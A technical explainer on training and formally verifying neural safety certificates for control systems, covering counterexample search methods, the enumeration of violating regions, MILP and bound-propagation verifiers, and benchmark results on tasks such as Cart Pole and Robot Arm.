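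The factor η_l = 0.8 shortens the step, and η_a = 0.5 turns it from the gradient g toward b. The first trial follows g alone. After one failure the direction is half g and half b, and after three it is one-eighth g and seven-eighths b. The direction always includes some of g, so a short enough step still raises the objective.

In the example with the horizontal boundary, n = (0, 1) and b = (0.995, −0.1). The fourth trial, after three cuts, succeeds and moves the state 0.045 to the right and 0.002 up. If the gradients stay the same, ten steps move the search 0.43 along the boundary, compared with 0.001 for plain backtracking, and raise the objective about five times as much.

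In the journal version of the paper, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that turning away from the gradient speeds up the search because it needs far fewer backtracking steps, although the same turn would slow down an unconstrained search. They chose a small η_a, which turns the step quickly, because the direction of the counterexamples near the boundary usually differs a lot from the gradient. Their evidence for the method's speed is experimental, and they leave a theoretical analysis of its convergence open.

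If g and n are exactly parallel, b̂ is zero and the method has no direction to move in. Stopping there is reasonable, because parallel gradients are the standard first-order condition for a maximum on the boundary. But the maximum may be only local, and a worse violation may exist elsewhere. Plain backtracking stops much earlier, wherever the two directions are nearly parallel.

### Results on the nine tasks

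Yang and colleagues ran the whole loop with each of the three searches on the Cersyve-9 tasks. The table gives fine-tuning iterations in thousands, with the fine-tuning time in brackets. "Limit" means the loop had not produced a verified certificate after 100,000 iterations.

| Task | State variables | Projected boundary search | PGD with backtracking | Boundary-guided backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
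| Double Integrator | 2 | 1.6 (25 s) | 1.2 (50 s) | 1.2 (29 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.5 (31 s) | 1.1 (55 s) | 1.1 (31 s) |
| Unicycle | 3 | Limit | 54.1 (3,964 s) | 6.9 (175 s) |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 41.0 (916 s) | 33.1 (2,370 s) | 5.9 (185 s) |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 21.8 (578 s) | 3.1 (224 s) | 1.6 (55 s) |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 43.8 (1,277 s) | 62.6 (4,590 s) | 2.4 (83 s) |
| Point Mass | 4 | Limit | 35.1 (3,199 s) | 8.6 (322 s) |
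| Robot Dog | 5 | Limit | 51.5 (3,436 s) | 6.3 (334 s) |
| Robot Arm | 6 | Limit | Limit | 25.2 (854 s) |

With two state variables, the choice of search hardly matters. The boundary is a curve, so 1,000 random starts probably reach most of it without moving along it. With three or more variables, boundary-guided backtracking was always the fastest, and on Robot Arm it was the only search that let the loop finish.

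On Cart Pole, it cut iterations from 62,600 to 2,400 and time from 77 minutes to 83 seconds. Time fell by a larger factor because each iteration of plain backtracking took about twice as long, which fits the explanation that plain backtracking spends its time shortening steps. The times include failed verifier calls, so they do not measure the search alone.

Projected boundary search had the lowest time per iteration on all five tasks that it finished, so its problem was the number of iterations it needed, not the time it took to return to the boundary. It failed on Unicycle, which has three variables, but finished three tasks with four, although Yang and colleagues associate its failures with high dimension. It failed on exactly the four tasks with a nonlinear safety rule, an obstacle or a wall, but the comparison doesn't show whether this is the cause.

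The table gives one figure for each method and task, but results can vary a great deal between runs. When Clement and colleagues retrained certificates with a PGD-based search from three random initializations, the time on Unicycle averaged 5,793 seconds with a standard deviation of 6,569. Chance could therefore account for a twofold difference such as the one on Quadrotor. The same method performed best on all seven of the larger tasks, which is better evidence than any single ratio.

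### How rare violating states are

Yang and colleagues write that counterexamples become extremely sparse in high-dimensional spaces. Whether they do depends on the shape of the set of violating states. If this set fills a share p of the box, the chance that at least one of N random samples hits it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table applies this to three shapes, with N = 1,000:

| Shape of the violating set | Share of a 2-D box | Share of a 6-D box | Chance of a hit in 2-D | Chance of a hit in 6-D |
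|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch covering a tenth of each axis | 1% | 0.0001% | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Layer along every side of the box, 1% of its width deep | 4% | 11% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Patch on one side, 1% deep and a tenth wide along the other axes | 0.1% | 0.00001% | 63% | 0.01% |

The patch in the first row shrinks by a factor of ten with each added variable. With six variables, random sampling would need about 690,000 samples for an even chance of hitting it. The layer in the second row takes up a growing share of the box, because more of a box's volume lies near its sides as dimensions are added.

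Both shapes probably occur during training. A pre-trained certified set that is slightly too large in every direction has a layer of violating states along its boundary, which is easy to find in any dimension. Once training has removed most of this layer, the remaining violating states are more like the patches in the third row. This would explain why the search on Robot Arm stopped finding violating states partway through the run.

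Clement and colleagues tested random sampling by drawing states uniformly from the box in each iteration and training on those that violated a condition. On Pendulum, which has two variables, the loop took an average of 1,934 iterations to produce a verified certificate. On Robot Arm, which has six, it had not produced one after 5,000 iterations.

A gradient search can reach the patch from any start in the region where the gradient leads there, while a random sample has to land inside the patch itself. If this region spans half of each axis, it fills 1.6% of a 6-D box, so about 16 of 1,000 starts would lead to a patch that random samples would usually miss. This advantage also shrinks as the dimension grows. With ten variables, a region spanning half of each axis fills 0.1% of the box, so only about one start in 1,000 would succeed.

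The certified set can be tiny too, which matters for any search that has to start inside it. In the ten-variable problem that Liu and colleagues studied, it took up between 0.006% and 0.02% of the state space, depending on how strongly the training loss rewarded a large set. A batch of 1,000 uniform samples from the state space would usually contain no state from the certified set.

### Ten state variables without a formal verifier

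That problem is a quadcopter balancing a pendulum on top. Ten variables describe the angles of both and how fast they change, and the controller sets the thrust and three torques within fixed limits. The safety rule jointly limits the quadcopter's tilt and the pendulum's angle from vertical. Liu and colleagues gave up formal guarantees to handle a system this large, and trained the certificate by search alone.

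In each round, the search moved 500 boundary states by 20 gradient steps. Half of these states were new random samples and half came from the previous round. The learner then updated the certificate on the worst states found, with more weight on the more serious violations.

Training never finished when the search returned only one counterexample per round. Liu and colleagues write that correcting one state can cause a violation at another, and that averaging over a batch of states makes such a deadlock less likely. Training took 2.5 hours with batches of 10 states and 1.9 hours with batches of 50 or 100. With batches of 500 it took 11 hours, because sampling so many states on the boundary is slow.

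After training, Liu and colleagues sampled 10,000 states on the boundary. At 99% of them, some permitted input could keep the system in the certified set. For a barrier function with a hand-chosen form and optimized parameters, the figure was 79%. They also simulated 5,000 runs that started inside the set and ended just after reaching its boundary. The system stayed inside in 99.6% of runs when the controller did nothing until the safety filter intervened, and in 99.0% with an aggressive controller. The certified set is smaller than the region the safety rule allows, so the system can leave the set without breaking the rule.

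These are strong results for a system with four more variables than the largest Cersyve-9 task, but the certificate is not valid, because about 100 of the 10,000 sampled boundary states failed the condition. Liu and colleagues then ran a stronger search, with 10,000 starting states and 50 gradient steps, and found a state with a saturation of 15.2, compared with an average of 1.75 among the sampled failures. Random sampling estimated the frequency of violations fairly well but understated how severe they could be.

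### When a search finds nothing

Even if none of 10,000 random boundary states had failed, that would not have proved the certificate valid. It would have shown, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.03% of the boundary violates the conditions, but a violating region covering a millionth of the boundary could still exist. A system in operation also doesn't visit states at random. As in the aircraft pursuit, a safety filter can let it reach the edge of the certified set, where violations are most likely.

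A gradient search that finds no violation does not give even this kind of bound, because it moves its samples in ways that depend on the certificate. It can miss a violating state if none of its starting points lie in the right region, if it stops at a local maximum, or if it runs out of steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in optimization for planning. Gradient descent is fast but typically finds only a local optimum, whereas a formal verifier computes bounds that hold over the whole box.

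In Yang and colleagues' runs with boundary-guided backtracking, the loop called the verifier 30 times across the nine tasks. On five tasks, the first call proved the certificate valid, so there were no violating states for the search to find. On the other four, the verifier found counterexamples in a total of 21 calls, 14 of them on Robot Arm. Each of these 21 calls came after a series of searches had found nothing.

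Missing a violating state adds time but cannot make the final certificate unsafe, because the verifier still has to prove both conditions. Clement and colleagues attribute the misses to the narrow neighbourhood that gradient search explores around each state, and they replaced gradient search with a method that maps whole regions of violating states.

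## Finding whole regions of violating states

A gradient search returns single states close to where it began, no more than one unit away with the settings of Yang and colleagues. Clement and colleagues argue that this range is too short. If no search starts near the remaining violations, the loop finds none of them and calls the slow verifier too early. Isolated states also give the learner little information about the shape of the faulty region, so violations next to a corrected state can remain. Clement and colleagues therefore map the faulty regions first and then draw training states from the map.

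### The violation set

The violation set Γ contains every state at which the certificate breaks one of its two conditions:

Γ = {x : V(x) ≤ 0 and max{h(x), V(f(x))} > 0}

The certificate is valid exactly when Γ is empty. In the one-dimensional example with b = 2.5, Γ consists of the interval with x between 2.333 and 2.5 and its mirror image on the left. A gradient search returns points from these intervals, while a map would give the intervals themselves.

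Γ is a preimage, the set of inputs that a function maps to a chosen set of outputs. Here the function maps a state x to a pair of numbers, V(x) and max{h(x), V(f(x))}, and the chosen outputs are the pairs in which the first number is at most zero and the second is positive.

Computing the violation set exactly is very hard in general. Even finding a single violating input of a neural network is NP-complete. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting violating inputs is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions. They treat the inputs as a very fine grid so that the count is finite. Their proof uses a known translation of logical formulas into networks, in which each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violating inputs would therefore also count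 the solutions of any such formula, which is a standard hard problem in #P. Listing separate boxes that exactly fill the violation set is at least as hard, because the number of violating inputs can be computed from the boxes.

The same paper gives an exact algorithm for counting violating inputs. It runs a verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for an input that violates the property and once to look for one that satisfies it. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. On a toy network with two inputs, it counted 8,951 violating points on a grid of 10,201. The method needs too many verifier calls to be usable on moderately large networks. A training loop would also have to repeat the count as the certificate changed.

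### Boxes from decision trees

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, settle for an approximate map that is right with high probability. Applied to violating states, their method, RF-ProVe, has five steps:

1. Draw random states from the whole domain and label each one as violating or not. Marzari and colleagues used 20,000.
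2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees, each to a different random resample of the labelled states. A tree splits the domain by a threshold on one variable at a time, such as "speed above 2", so each of its leaves is a box with sides parallel to the axes. With a depth of five, a tree has at most 32 leaves.
3. Keep the leaves in which every labelled state is violating.
4. Test each of these boxes with n violating states. If it does not already contain that many, draw n new ones at random from the box and discard it if any of them turns out not to violate a condition.
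5. Use a fresh random sample to estimate the share of the violation set that the boxes cover. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise add the boxes from the next tree.

The number n follows from a short argument. If less than a share R of a box is violating, the chance that n random states from it are all violating is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to an acceptable error probability δ gives:

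n = ln δ / ln R

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. The fourth step matters because a leaf with only a few labelled states can look pure by chance. On a network from the aerospace control task DubinsRejoin, Marzari and colleagues found that 3.4% of the boxes' volume was wrong without this step and 0.3% with it. The final map had 136 boxes, covered 90% of the preimage and took 66 seconds. A competing method, PREMAP, guarantees that its boxes contain no wrong inputs, but it took 656 seconds and produced 1,002 boxes that covered 79% of the preimage.

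The guarantee on coverage is weaker than the one on purity. Marzari and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage, but the proof assumes that the preimage is made of boxes that are not too narrow. For trees of depth five and the values of R and δ above, the bound also requires more than 1.4 million sampled states when there are two variables, and each further variable multiplies that number by 32. A sample of 20,000 states is too small for the bound, so the evidence for coverage is the estimate in the fifth step, which misses any region that contains no sampled state.

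### Enumeration inside the training loop

Clement and colleagues adapted this method to a certificate that changes during training. At fixed intervals, their program labels random states under the current certificate, fits the trees and selects boxes that should together cover a chosen share of the violation set, such as 95%. It then draws states from the boxes and checks each one against the two conditions. The learner trains only on the states that fail. If too few fail, the program searches for more by slightly changing violating states it has already found. After a set number of iterations without any violating state, the loop calls the verifier as before.

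The boxes can include valid states because the program checks every state. These valid states waste some samples but do not distort the training. Missing a region is more serious, because its violations remain in the certificate until the verifier finds them.

The trees make random sampling more productive, but they still depend on it. If violating states fill 0.1% of the domain, about 20 of 20,000 random states will be violating, which may be enough for the trees to enclose the region in a box ten times its size. One in ten states drawn from this box is then violating, compared with one in 1,000 from the whole domain. If violating states fill only a millionth of the domain, 20,000 random states will miss them 98% of the time, so the trees will have no violating states to enclose.

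### Results on five tasks

Clement and colleagues compared enumeration with a PGD search on four Cersyve-9 tasks and RoboRacer. For each method and task, they trained value networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons from three random initializations. They tuned each method's settings separately with the same budget, aiming for a high true feasible rate (TFR) and few verifier calls. The table gives means and standard deviations, with times in seconds for the whole run.

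| Task | TFR, PGD | TFR, enumeration | Verifier calls, PGD | Verifier calls, enumeration | Time, PGD | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% ± 0.2 | 97.4% ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 219 ± 39 | 108 ± 32 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% ± 1.2 | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 5,793 ± 6,569 | 1,287 ± 823 |
| RoboRacer | None verified | 61.6% ± 10.5 | – | 6.3 ± 1.2 | Timeout | 1,729 ± 21 |
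| Cart Pole | 45.9% ± 4.7 | 45.0% ± 4.8 | 4.7 ± 2.5 | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 8,326 ± 1,897 | 1,970 ± 1,058 |
| Robot Arm | 49.0% ± 8.3 | 69.9% ± 2.2 | 9.0 ± 10.4 | 7.0 ± 2.6 | 7,955 ± 10,340 | 1,732 ± 404 |

The clearest gain in quality is on Robot Arm, the task with the most state variables, where the certified set grew from 49.0% to 69.9% of the truly safe states, a difference of about four standard errors. On RoboRacer, only enumeration produced a verified certificate, although its TFR varied a lot between runs. TFR changed little or not at all on the other three tasks. On Cart Pole, the average certified region was slightly smaller, although the paper's abstract reports larger regions on every benchmark.

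Enumeration was faster on average wherever both methods finished. The difference is much larger than the variation between runs on Pendulum and Cart Pole, but on Unicycle and Robot Arm it may come from one or two very slow PGD runs. The mean and standard deviation of the three runs on Robot Arm imply that at least one took more than five hours. The 150-minute time limit therefore cannot have applied to whole runs, and it is unclear what stopped the PGD runs on RoboRacer. The PGD runs were also much slower than the boundary-guided backtracking runs that Yang and colleagues reported, so enumeration's advantage over that search may be smaller.

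The figures give little support to the argument about early verifier calls. In the PGD runs on Robot Arm, the final verifier call took 47 seconds on average. If the other calls took about as long, nine calls account for roughly 5% of the average run. The same calculation gives about 1% on Cart Pole. So most of the time saved must have come from the searches and weight updates, which fits the other half of the argument, that states from whole regions are better training data than isolated ones. Enumeration also did not prevent early calls, since on Robot Arm the verifier still found violating states an average of six times per run after enumeration had stopped finding any.

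### Random sampling, a second verifier and larger networks

Clement and colleagues compared enumeration with the random sampling described earlier, using the same update rule and verification schedule for both. On Pendulum, enumeration took 1,563 ± 111 iterations and random sampling took 1,934 ± 506. With three runs each, this is not a clear difference. On Robot Arm, where random sampling had failed, enumeration took 2,129 ± 81 iterations. Some of enumeration's advantage may come from its fallback step, because the description of the random baseline does not mention one.

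In another test, they varied the verifier and the network size. One verifier uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact method that Yang and colleagues also use. The other, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a network's output and divides the problem into smaller parts where the bounds are too loose. The table gives the number of iterations needed on Pendulum.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Search | With MILP | With α,β-CROWN |
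|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | PGD | 2,014 ± 141 | 1,866 ± 384 |
| 32 | Enumeration | 1,563 ± 111 | 1,704 ± 457 |
| 64 | PGD | 965 ± 277 | 906 ± 195 |
| 64 | Enumeration | 496 ± 50 | 609 ± 139 |

Enumeration needed fewer iterations in all four comparisons, although the gap for the smaller network with α,β-CROWN is well within the spread. Both methods needed fewer iterations with the larger network, and the average TFR was always between 96% and 98%. But Pendulum has only two state variables, and even random sampling works on it. The test therefore doesn't show whether enumeration keeps its advantage with larger networks on a task like Robot Arm.

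### Why boxes can fit badly

Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain on Cart Pole to the shape of the boxes. The task's nonlinear dynamics give the certified set a curved boundary. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes fit this boundary only roughly, so many states drawn from the boxes are not violating.

A slanted boundary is enough to cause this problem. Suppose the violating states form a straight strip running diagonally across a plane, with a width of 1% of its length. In a single box around the strip, only 2% of the states are violating. Raising this share to roughly half takes about 25 small boxes along the diagonal. With more variables, a layer that slants across every axis needs many boxes in each direction along its surface, and these counts multiply.

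Curvature may not be the whole explanation, since Pendulum and Unicycle also have nonlinear dynamics and enumeration did at least as well as PGD on both. Clement and colleagues suggest using shapes that can follow a slanted boundary, such as rotated boxes and general polyhedra. Their largest task, Robot Arm, has six state variables, and they leave systems with more to future work.

### Enumerating every linear piece

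Despite the worst-case result on counting, an exact map of a small network is still possible. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) compute one for Lyapunov functions in continuous time. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Within a region where no neuron switches between the two, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The surfaces where neurons switch therefore divide the state space into polytopes, and V has a constant slope on each.

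Hyperlyve starts in one polytope, crosses each of its faces into the neighbouring polytopes and continues until it has visited them all. It does this first for the polytopes that the first layer creates. The second layer subdivides each of these independently, so separate processors can work on them in parallel.

The program then checks the two Lyapunov conditions on each piece. V must be positive away from the resting point, and the program only needs to check this at the corners, because a linear function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner. V must also fall along every trajectory, so ∇V · f(x) must be negative, where ∇V is the slope of V and f(x) is the system's rate of change (not the next state, since time is continuous). Since ∇V is constant on the piece, only f varies. A local optimizer first searches for a state that breaks this condition, and if it finds none, the program computes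 bounds to prove that none exists. Before retraining, the learner moves each such counterexample to the worst violation a local optimizer can find nearby.

The loop thus receives at least one counterexample from every piece that contains a violation. In one example, Yarbrough and colleagues used the two-variable system from the earlier Lyapunov example. A network with eight neurons divided the domain into 16 pieces, ten of which contained violations.

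Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on certificates from early and late in training. Times are in seconds, and each run had a one-hour limit.

| Certificate | First counterexample, α,β-CROWN | First counterexample, Vibecheck | First counterexample, Hyperlyve | All pieces, Hyperlyve | Counterexamples, Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, early | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 221 |
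| Lorenz system, late | 47.3 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 1 |
| Two-link robot arm, early | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 136.2 | 545 |
| Two-link robot arm, late | 3,159.7 | Timeout | 13.2 | 124.9 | 1 |

Early in training, all three programs find a first counterexample within three seconds, but Hyperlyve goes on to find hundreds more. Late in training, when violations are rare, Hyperlyve is faster. On the robot arm, it found the only remaining counterexample in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN needed almost 53 minutes. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that the additional counterexamples improve training, but they did not train the same certificate with one counterexample per round for comparison.

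If Hyperlyve finds no counterexample on any piece, this proves the certificate valid except in a tiny neighbourhood of the resting point, which the program leaves out. Enumeration with decision trees always needs a separate verifier. The amount of computation the exact method needs depends on the number of pieces. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that even counting the pieces is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer. Trained networks can be much easier than the worst case. For an epidemic model with ten state variables, a Lyapunov network with 24 neurons had only 107 pieces, and training and verification together took 77 seconds. But a control network with eight inputs and 512 neurons had 6.4 million pieces, and Hyperlyve took about 16 minutes to list them without checking any conditions.

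The certificates of Yang and colleagues would be harder to enumerate than a Lyapunov network of the same size. Forward invariance compares V(x) with V(f(x)), and the next state f(x) may lie on a different piece of V, so the program would have to enumerate the pieces of the combined network. For a task with nonlinear dynamics, this network contains V twice and the dynamics network once, for a total of 192 ReLU neurons instead of 64. Yarbrough and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that the number of pieces in a random network grows like mᵖ/p! for m neurons and p inputs. With six inputs, tripling the neurons multiplies this estimate by 729.

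### Boxes that the verifier could not clear

A verifier that divides the state space can also supply spread-out training data. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, cover the space with coarse boxes and compute bounds on the certificate's conditions over each one. If the bounds prove that the conditions hold throughout a box, the verifier clears it. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again, because bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. If the verifier cannot clear a box of the minimum size, its centre goes into the training data. The verifier runs after every 20 passes through the training data.

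Wang and colleagues tested this on a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 neurons. Their loop produced a verified certificate in 1,214 seconds. With an SMT solver as the verifier, the loop reached its limit of 100 rounds after 5,312 seconds without producing a verified certificate, and the final network violated the barrier condition at 0.8% of the test states. Each verification took about 15 seconds with either method, but the time per counterexample was 0.004 seconds with boxes and 1.34 seconds with the SMT solver. This suggests that a typical round produced thousands of training states with boxes and about ten with the solver.

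Not all of these states are real counterexamples, and an uncleared box may contain none, because the method bounds the certificate, its slope and the dynamics separately and then combines the worst cases, which may not occur at the same state. False alarms do little harm during training, because the learner applies its ordinary loss to the new states and does not automatically push them out of the safe set. But if the bounds are still too loose at the minimum box size, the verifier will reject a valid certificate.

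The larger problem is the number of boxes. The starting boxes in these experiments extend 0.2 from their centres along each axis, and the minimum is 0.005. If each split halves a box along every axis, six splits bring it below the minimum and produce 64 small boxes per axis. One starting box can then become 4,096 boxes with two state variables and about 69 billion with six. The actual number is usually lower because the verifier splits only the boxes it cannot clear. Even so, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that time and memory grow exponentially with the number of variables.

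Uncleared boxes are also good places to start a gradient search. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), the verifier divides the domain in a similar way, then uses random or PGD search to look for counterexamples in some of the parts, usually the one with the worst bound. Searching a small part is much easier than searching the whole domain and more likely to find violations that training missed. The method then shrinks the region to be certified until it excludes these violations, without restarting the verification.

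## What the formal verifier adds and what it costs

A formal verifier checks every state in the domain, whereas a search checks only the states it visits. Most neural network verifiers determine whether a network's output can land in a certain region when its inputs come from a given box. The conditions on a safety certificate are implications that link two functions, so researchers first have to rewrite them in this form.

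### Turning an implication into one query

Yang and colleagues stack the two functions into a single network with two outputs. For forward invariance, this network is:

M(x) = (V(x), V(f(x)))

A state violates the condition if the first output is zero or below and the second is positive. On a plane with the first output on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, these outputs fill the upper left quadrant. The verifier looks for a state whose output lands there:

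find x in the box such that y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, where (y₁, y₂) = M(x)

If the box contains no counterexample, the condition holds everywhere in it. In the one-dimensional example with b = 2.5, the state 2.4 is a counterexample because its outputs, (−0.1, 0.1), lie in the forbidden quadrant. The outputs of the states 2 and 3, (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), lie outside that quadrant.

For constraint satisfaction, h(x) replaces V(f(x)), so a full check needs two queries. The forward invariance query is usually harder and contains 192 ReLU neurons on a task with nonlinear dynamics. The constraint satisfaction query contains the value network once and, if the safety rule is nonlinear, a 32-neuron network that represents h.

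Yang and colleagues gave neither query an objective to maximize. This makes the problem simpler, but the learner receives an arbitrary violating state, which may violate the condition only slightly.

### One ReLU neuron as a mixed-integer program

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron consists of two linear pieces, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can select between them.

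Let a be the neuron's input, z its output and d the on/off variable, and suppose that a always lies between −2 and 3 when the state is in the box. The encoding is:

z ≥ a

z ≥ 0

z ≤ a + 2(1 − d)

z ≤ 3d

If d = 1, the third line becomes z ≤ a, which together with the first line gives z = a. If d = 0, the fourth line becomes z ≤ 0, which together with the second gives z = 0. The constraints also force d to be 1 when a is positive and 0 when a is negative. For a = 1.5, setting d to 0 would require z to be at least 1.5 and at most 0, which is impossible. For a = −1, setting d to 1 would likewise require z to be at least 0 and at most −1.

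The numbers 2 and 3 in the encoding come from the bounds on a, so the verifier must first compute bounds for every neuron. If the bounds show that a is never negative, the neuron is always on and z = a, with no need for an on/off variable. If a is never positive, z = 0. Yang and colleagues compute the bounds with CROWN, which later developed into α,β-CROWN.

The solver uses a method called branch-and-bound to avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones. It first lets each d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. This relaxed problem keeps all the real solutions and adds some false ones. For a = −1, for example, it allows any z between 0 and 0.6, although the real neuron outputs 0. If the relaxed problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise the solver sets one d to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the procedure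 for each case.

### What each kind of verifier returns

SMT solvers such as Z3 and dReal take the condition as a logical formula about real numbers. dReal also accepts functions such as sine and exponentials, for which no program can decide every formula exactly. It therefore either proves that the formula has no solution or reports that it has one if each constraint may be off by a small amount δ. With δ = 0.001, dReal may return a state where V(f(x)) is −0.0005, which is not a counterexample. The learner can detect this by computing V(f(x)), but it then has neither a violation to train on nor a proof. Training the certificate to meet its conditions by more than δ avoids the problem.

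A MILP solver returns either a proof or a state that is a real counterexample up to rounding. But it can handle only piecewise linear functions, so Cersyve-9 uses ReLU networks in place of nonlinear dynamics.

α,β-CROWN represents the third family, bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It replaces each nonlinear step in the network with straight lines above and below it, and combines these into a linear bound on the final output. Suppose the task is to prove that F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2 is positive for all x from −2 to 3. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. With a slope of 1, the bound on F is 0.5x + 0.2, which falls to −0.8 at x = −2 and proves nothing. With a slope of 0.5, the bound is 0.2 everywhere, and the proof is complete. The α in the program's name refers to such adjustable slopes, which it tunes by gradient ascent.

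In larger networks, even the best slopes may not be enough. The program then splits the box, or fixes a neuron as on or off, and computes new bounds on each part. Splitting the example at x = 0 would have worked with any slope, because the ReLU is exactly linear on each side. Li and colleagues write that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once.

The verifier can clear a box for forward invariance only if its bounds show that V is positive throughout the box or that V(f(x)) is negative throughout it. The required box size depends on the certificate's margin. In the one-dimensional example with b = 1.978, the certified set ends at 1.978, and states beyond about 1.985 have successors outside it. A box that contains both points cannot be cleared, so some boxes must be narrower than about 0.007. With b = 1.889, the gap is 0.037, and boxes five times as wide are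 enough. A certificate that covers slightly less of the safe set is therefore easier to verify this way.

α,β-CROWN has three verdicts: "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". The last can occur when the program reaches its time limit, and it gives the learner no counterexample, though the boxes that remain show where to look. The bounds themselves are differentiable, so they can also serve as a training loss.

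### Which verifier suits small networks

Yang and colleagues chose MILP because most of the more advanced methods were designed for image classifiers, which have far more inputs and neurons than a safety certificate. They write that the advanced methods do even worse than basic MILP on problems as small as theirs. For this they cite the 2021 paper on β-CROWN rather than comparing the methods on their own tasks.

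Li and colleagues argue the opposite. They write that SMT and MILP methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs and parallel computation, and that MILP works only for networks with a suitable structure, such as fairly shallow ReLU networks. Two of these researchers lead the team that develops α,β-CROWN, so they have a stake in the comparison.

The two positions concern problems of different sizes, and the tools overlap. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN itself uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks, with neuron bounds from its own bound propagation. Start-up time also matters at this scale. The competition's organisers measured a start-up overhead of 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, while Yang and colleagues' final MILP proof took less than that on five of the nine Cersyve-9 tasks. These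 times don't show which method is faster, because the two groups used different hardware and a training loop could avoid most of the overhead by loading the program once. Clement and colleagues ran their loop with both verifiers on Pendulum, but they compared iterations, not verification times.

MILP is a reasonable choice for a 64-neuron certificate when the dynamics are piecewise linear. Bound propagation has a clearer advantage when the dynamics contain sines or products of variables, since α,β-CROWN can bound many such functions directly. The proof then applies to the original equations instead of a network fitted to them.

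### Why the cost follows the number of linear pieces

Each combination of on and off neurons that occurs somewhere in the box corresponds to one linear piece of the network. Checking a condition on a single piece means solving an ordinary linear program, but the number of pieces makes the full check difficult.

The one-dimensional example shows how this works. Both of its functions consist of ReLUs:

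V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − b

clip(x, −1, 1) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

The forward invariance query uses V twice and the clip once, so it has six neurons and 64 on/off combinations. But the neurons switch only at x = −1, 0 and 1, so there are only four pieces to check. On the piece with x ≥ 1, a counterexample must satisfy x ≤ b and 1.5x − 1 ≥ b. With b = 1.978, x would have to be at most 1.978 and at least 1.985, which is impossible. On the piece from 0 to 1, the successor is 0.5x, which lies well inside the set. The other two pieces are mirror images of these, so the certificate is valid.

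A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ pieces, which for 192 neurons is a 58-digit number. The actual number is far smaller and varies widely with the weights, even between networks of the same size. Yang and colleagues estimated it by sampling a million states and counting the distinct on/off patterns of the neurons. This method undercounts because random samples miss small pieces, but verification time grew roughly in proportion to the estimate.

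The number of state variables is therefore a poor guide to how long the proof takes. Robot Arm has six state variables and its final proof took 5.5 seconds, while Cart Pole has four and took 171.5 seconds. Robot Arm has linear dynamics, which add hardly any pieces, whereas Cart Pole needs a dynamics network. Across all nine tasks, the final proofs took about 560 seconds, compared with about 2,070 seconds of fine-tuning. Cart Pole and Robot Dog accounted for almost 90% of the proof time.

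### Activation pattern alignment

Yang and colleagues reduced the number of pieces during pre-training, before the loop begins. Their method, activation pattern alignment (APA), penalizes neurons that switch between two nearby states. It takes a training state, adds a small random disturbance and compares each neuron's input a at the original state with its input a′ at the disturbed one. The penalty for the neuron is:

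min(aa′, 0) / min(aa′, −ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the training algorithm treats the denominator as a fixed number. If a and a′ have the same sign, their product is positive, so the numerator and the penalty are both 0. If a = 0.2 and a′ = −0.1, the product is −0.02 and the penalty is 1. The sum over all neurons is roughly the number of neurons that switched. Its gradient pushes each negative product upwards until a and a′ have the same sign.

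Weight decay, a common alternative, constantly shrinks all the weights. APA acts only on neurons that switch between the two states, so it interferes less with learning. On average, APA cut the number of pieces to about a fifth in dynamics networks and a quarter in value networks. Weight decay also reduced the number in value networks but increased it in dynamics networks. A third method, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) loss, which researchers designed to make networks robust to disturbances rather than to reduce the number of pieces, increased it in both.

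The table gives the time in seconds of the final, successful verifier call.

| Task | No regularization | APA | Weight decay | SNR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 30.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 13.6 |
| Unicycle | 2,597.5 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 393.3 |
| Lane Keep | 202.4 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 1,540.9 |
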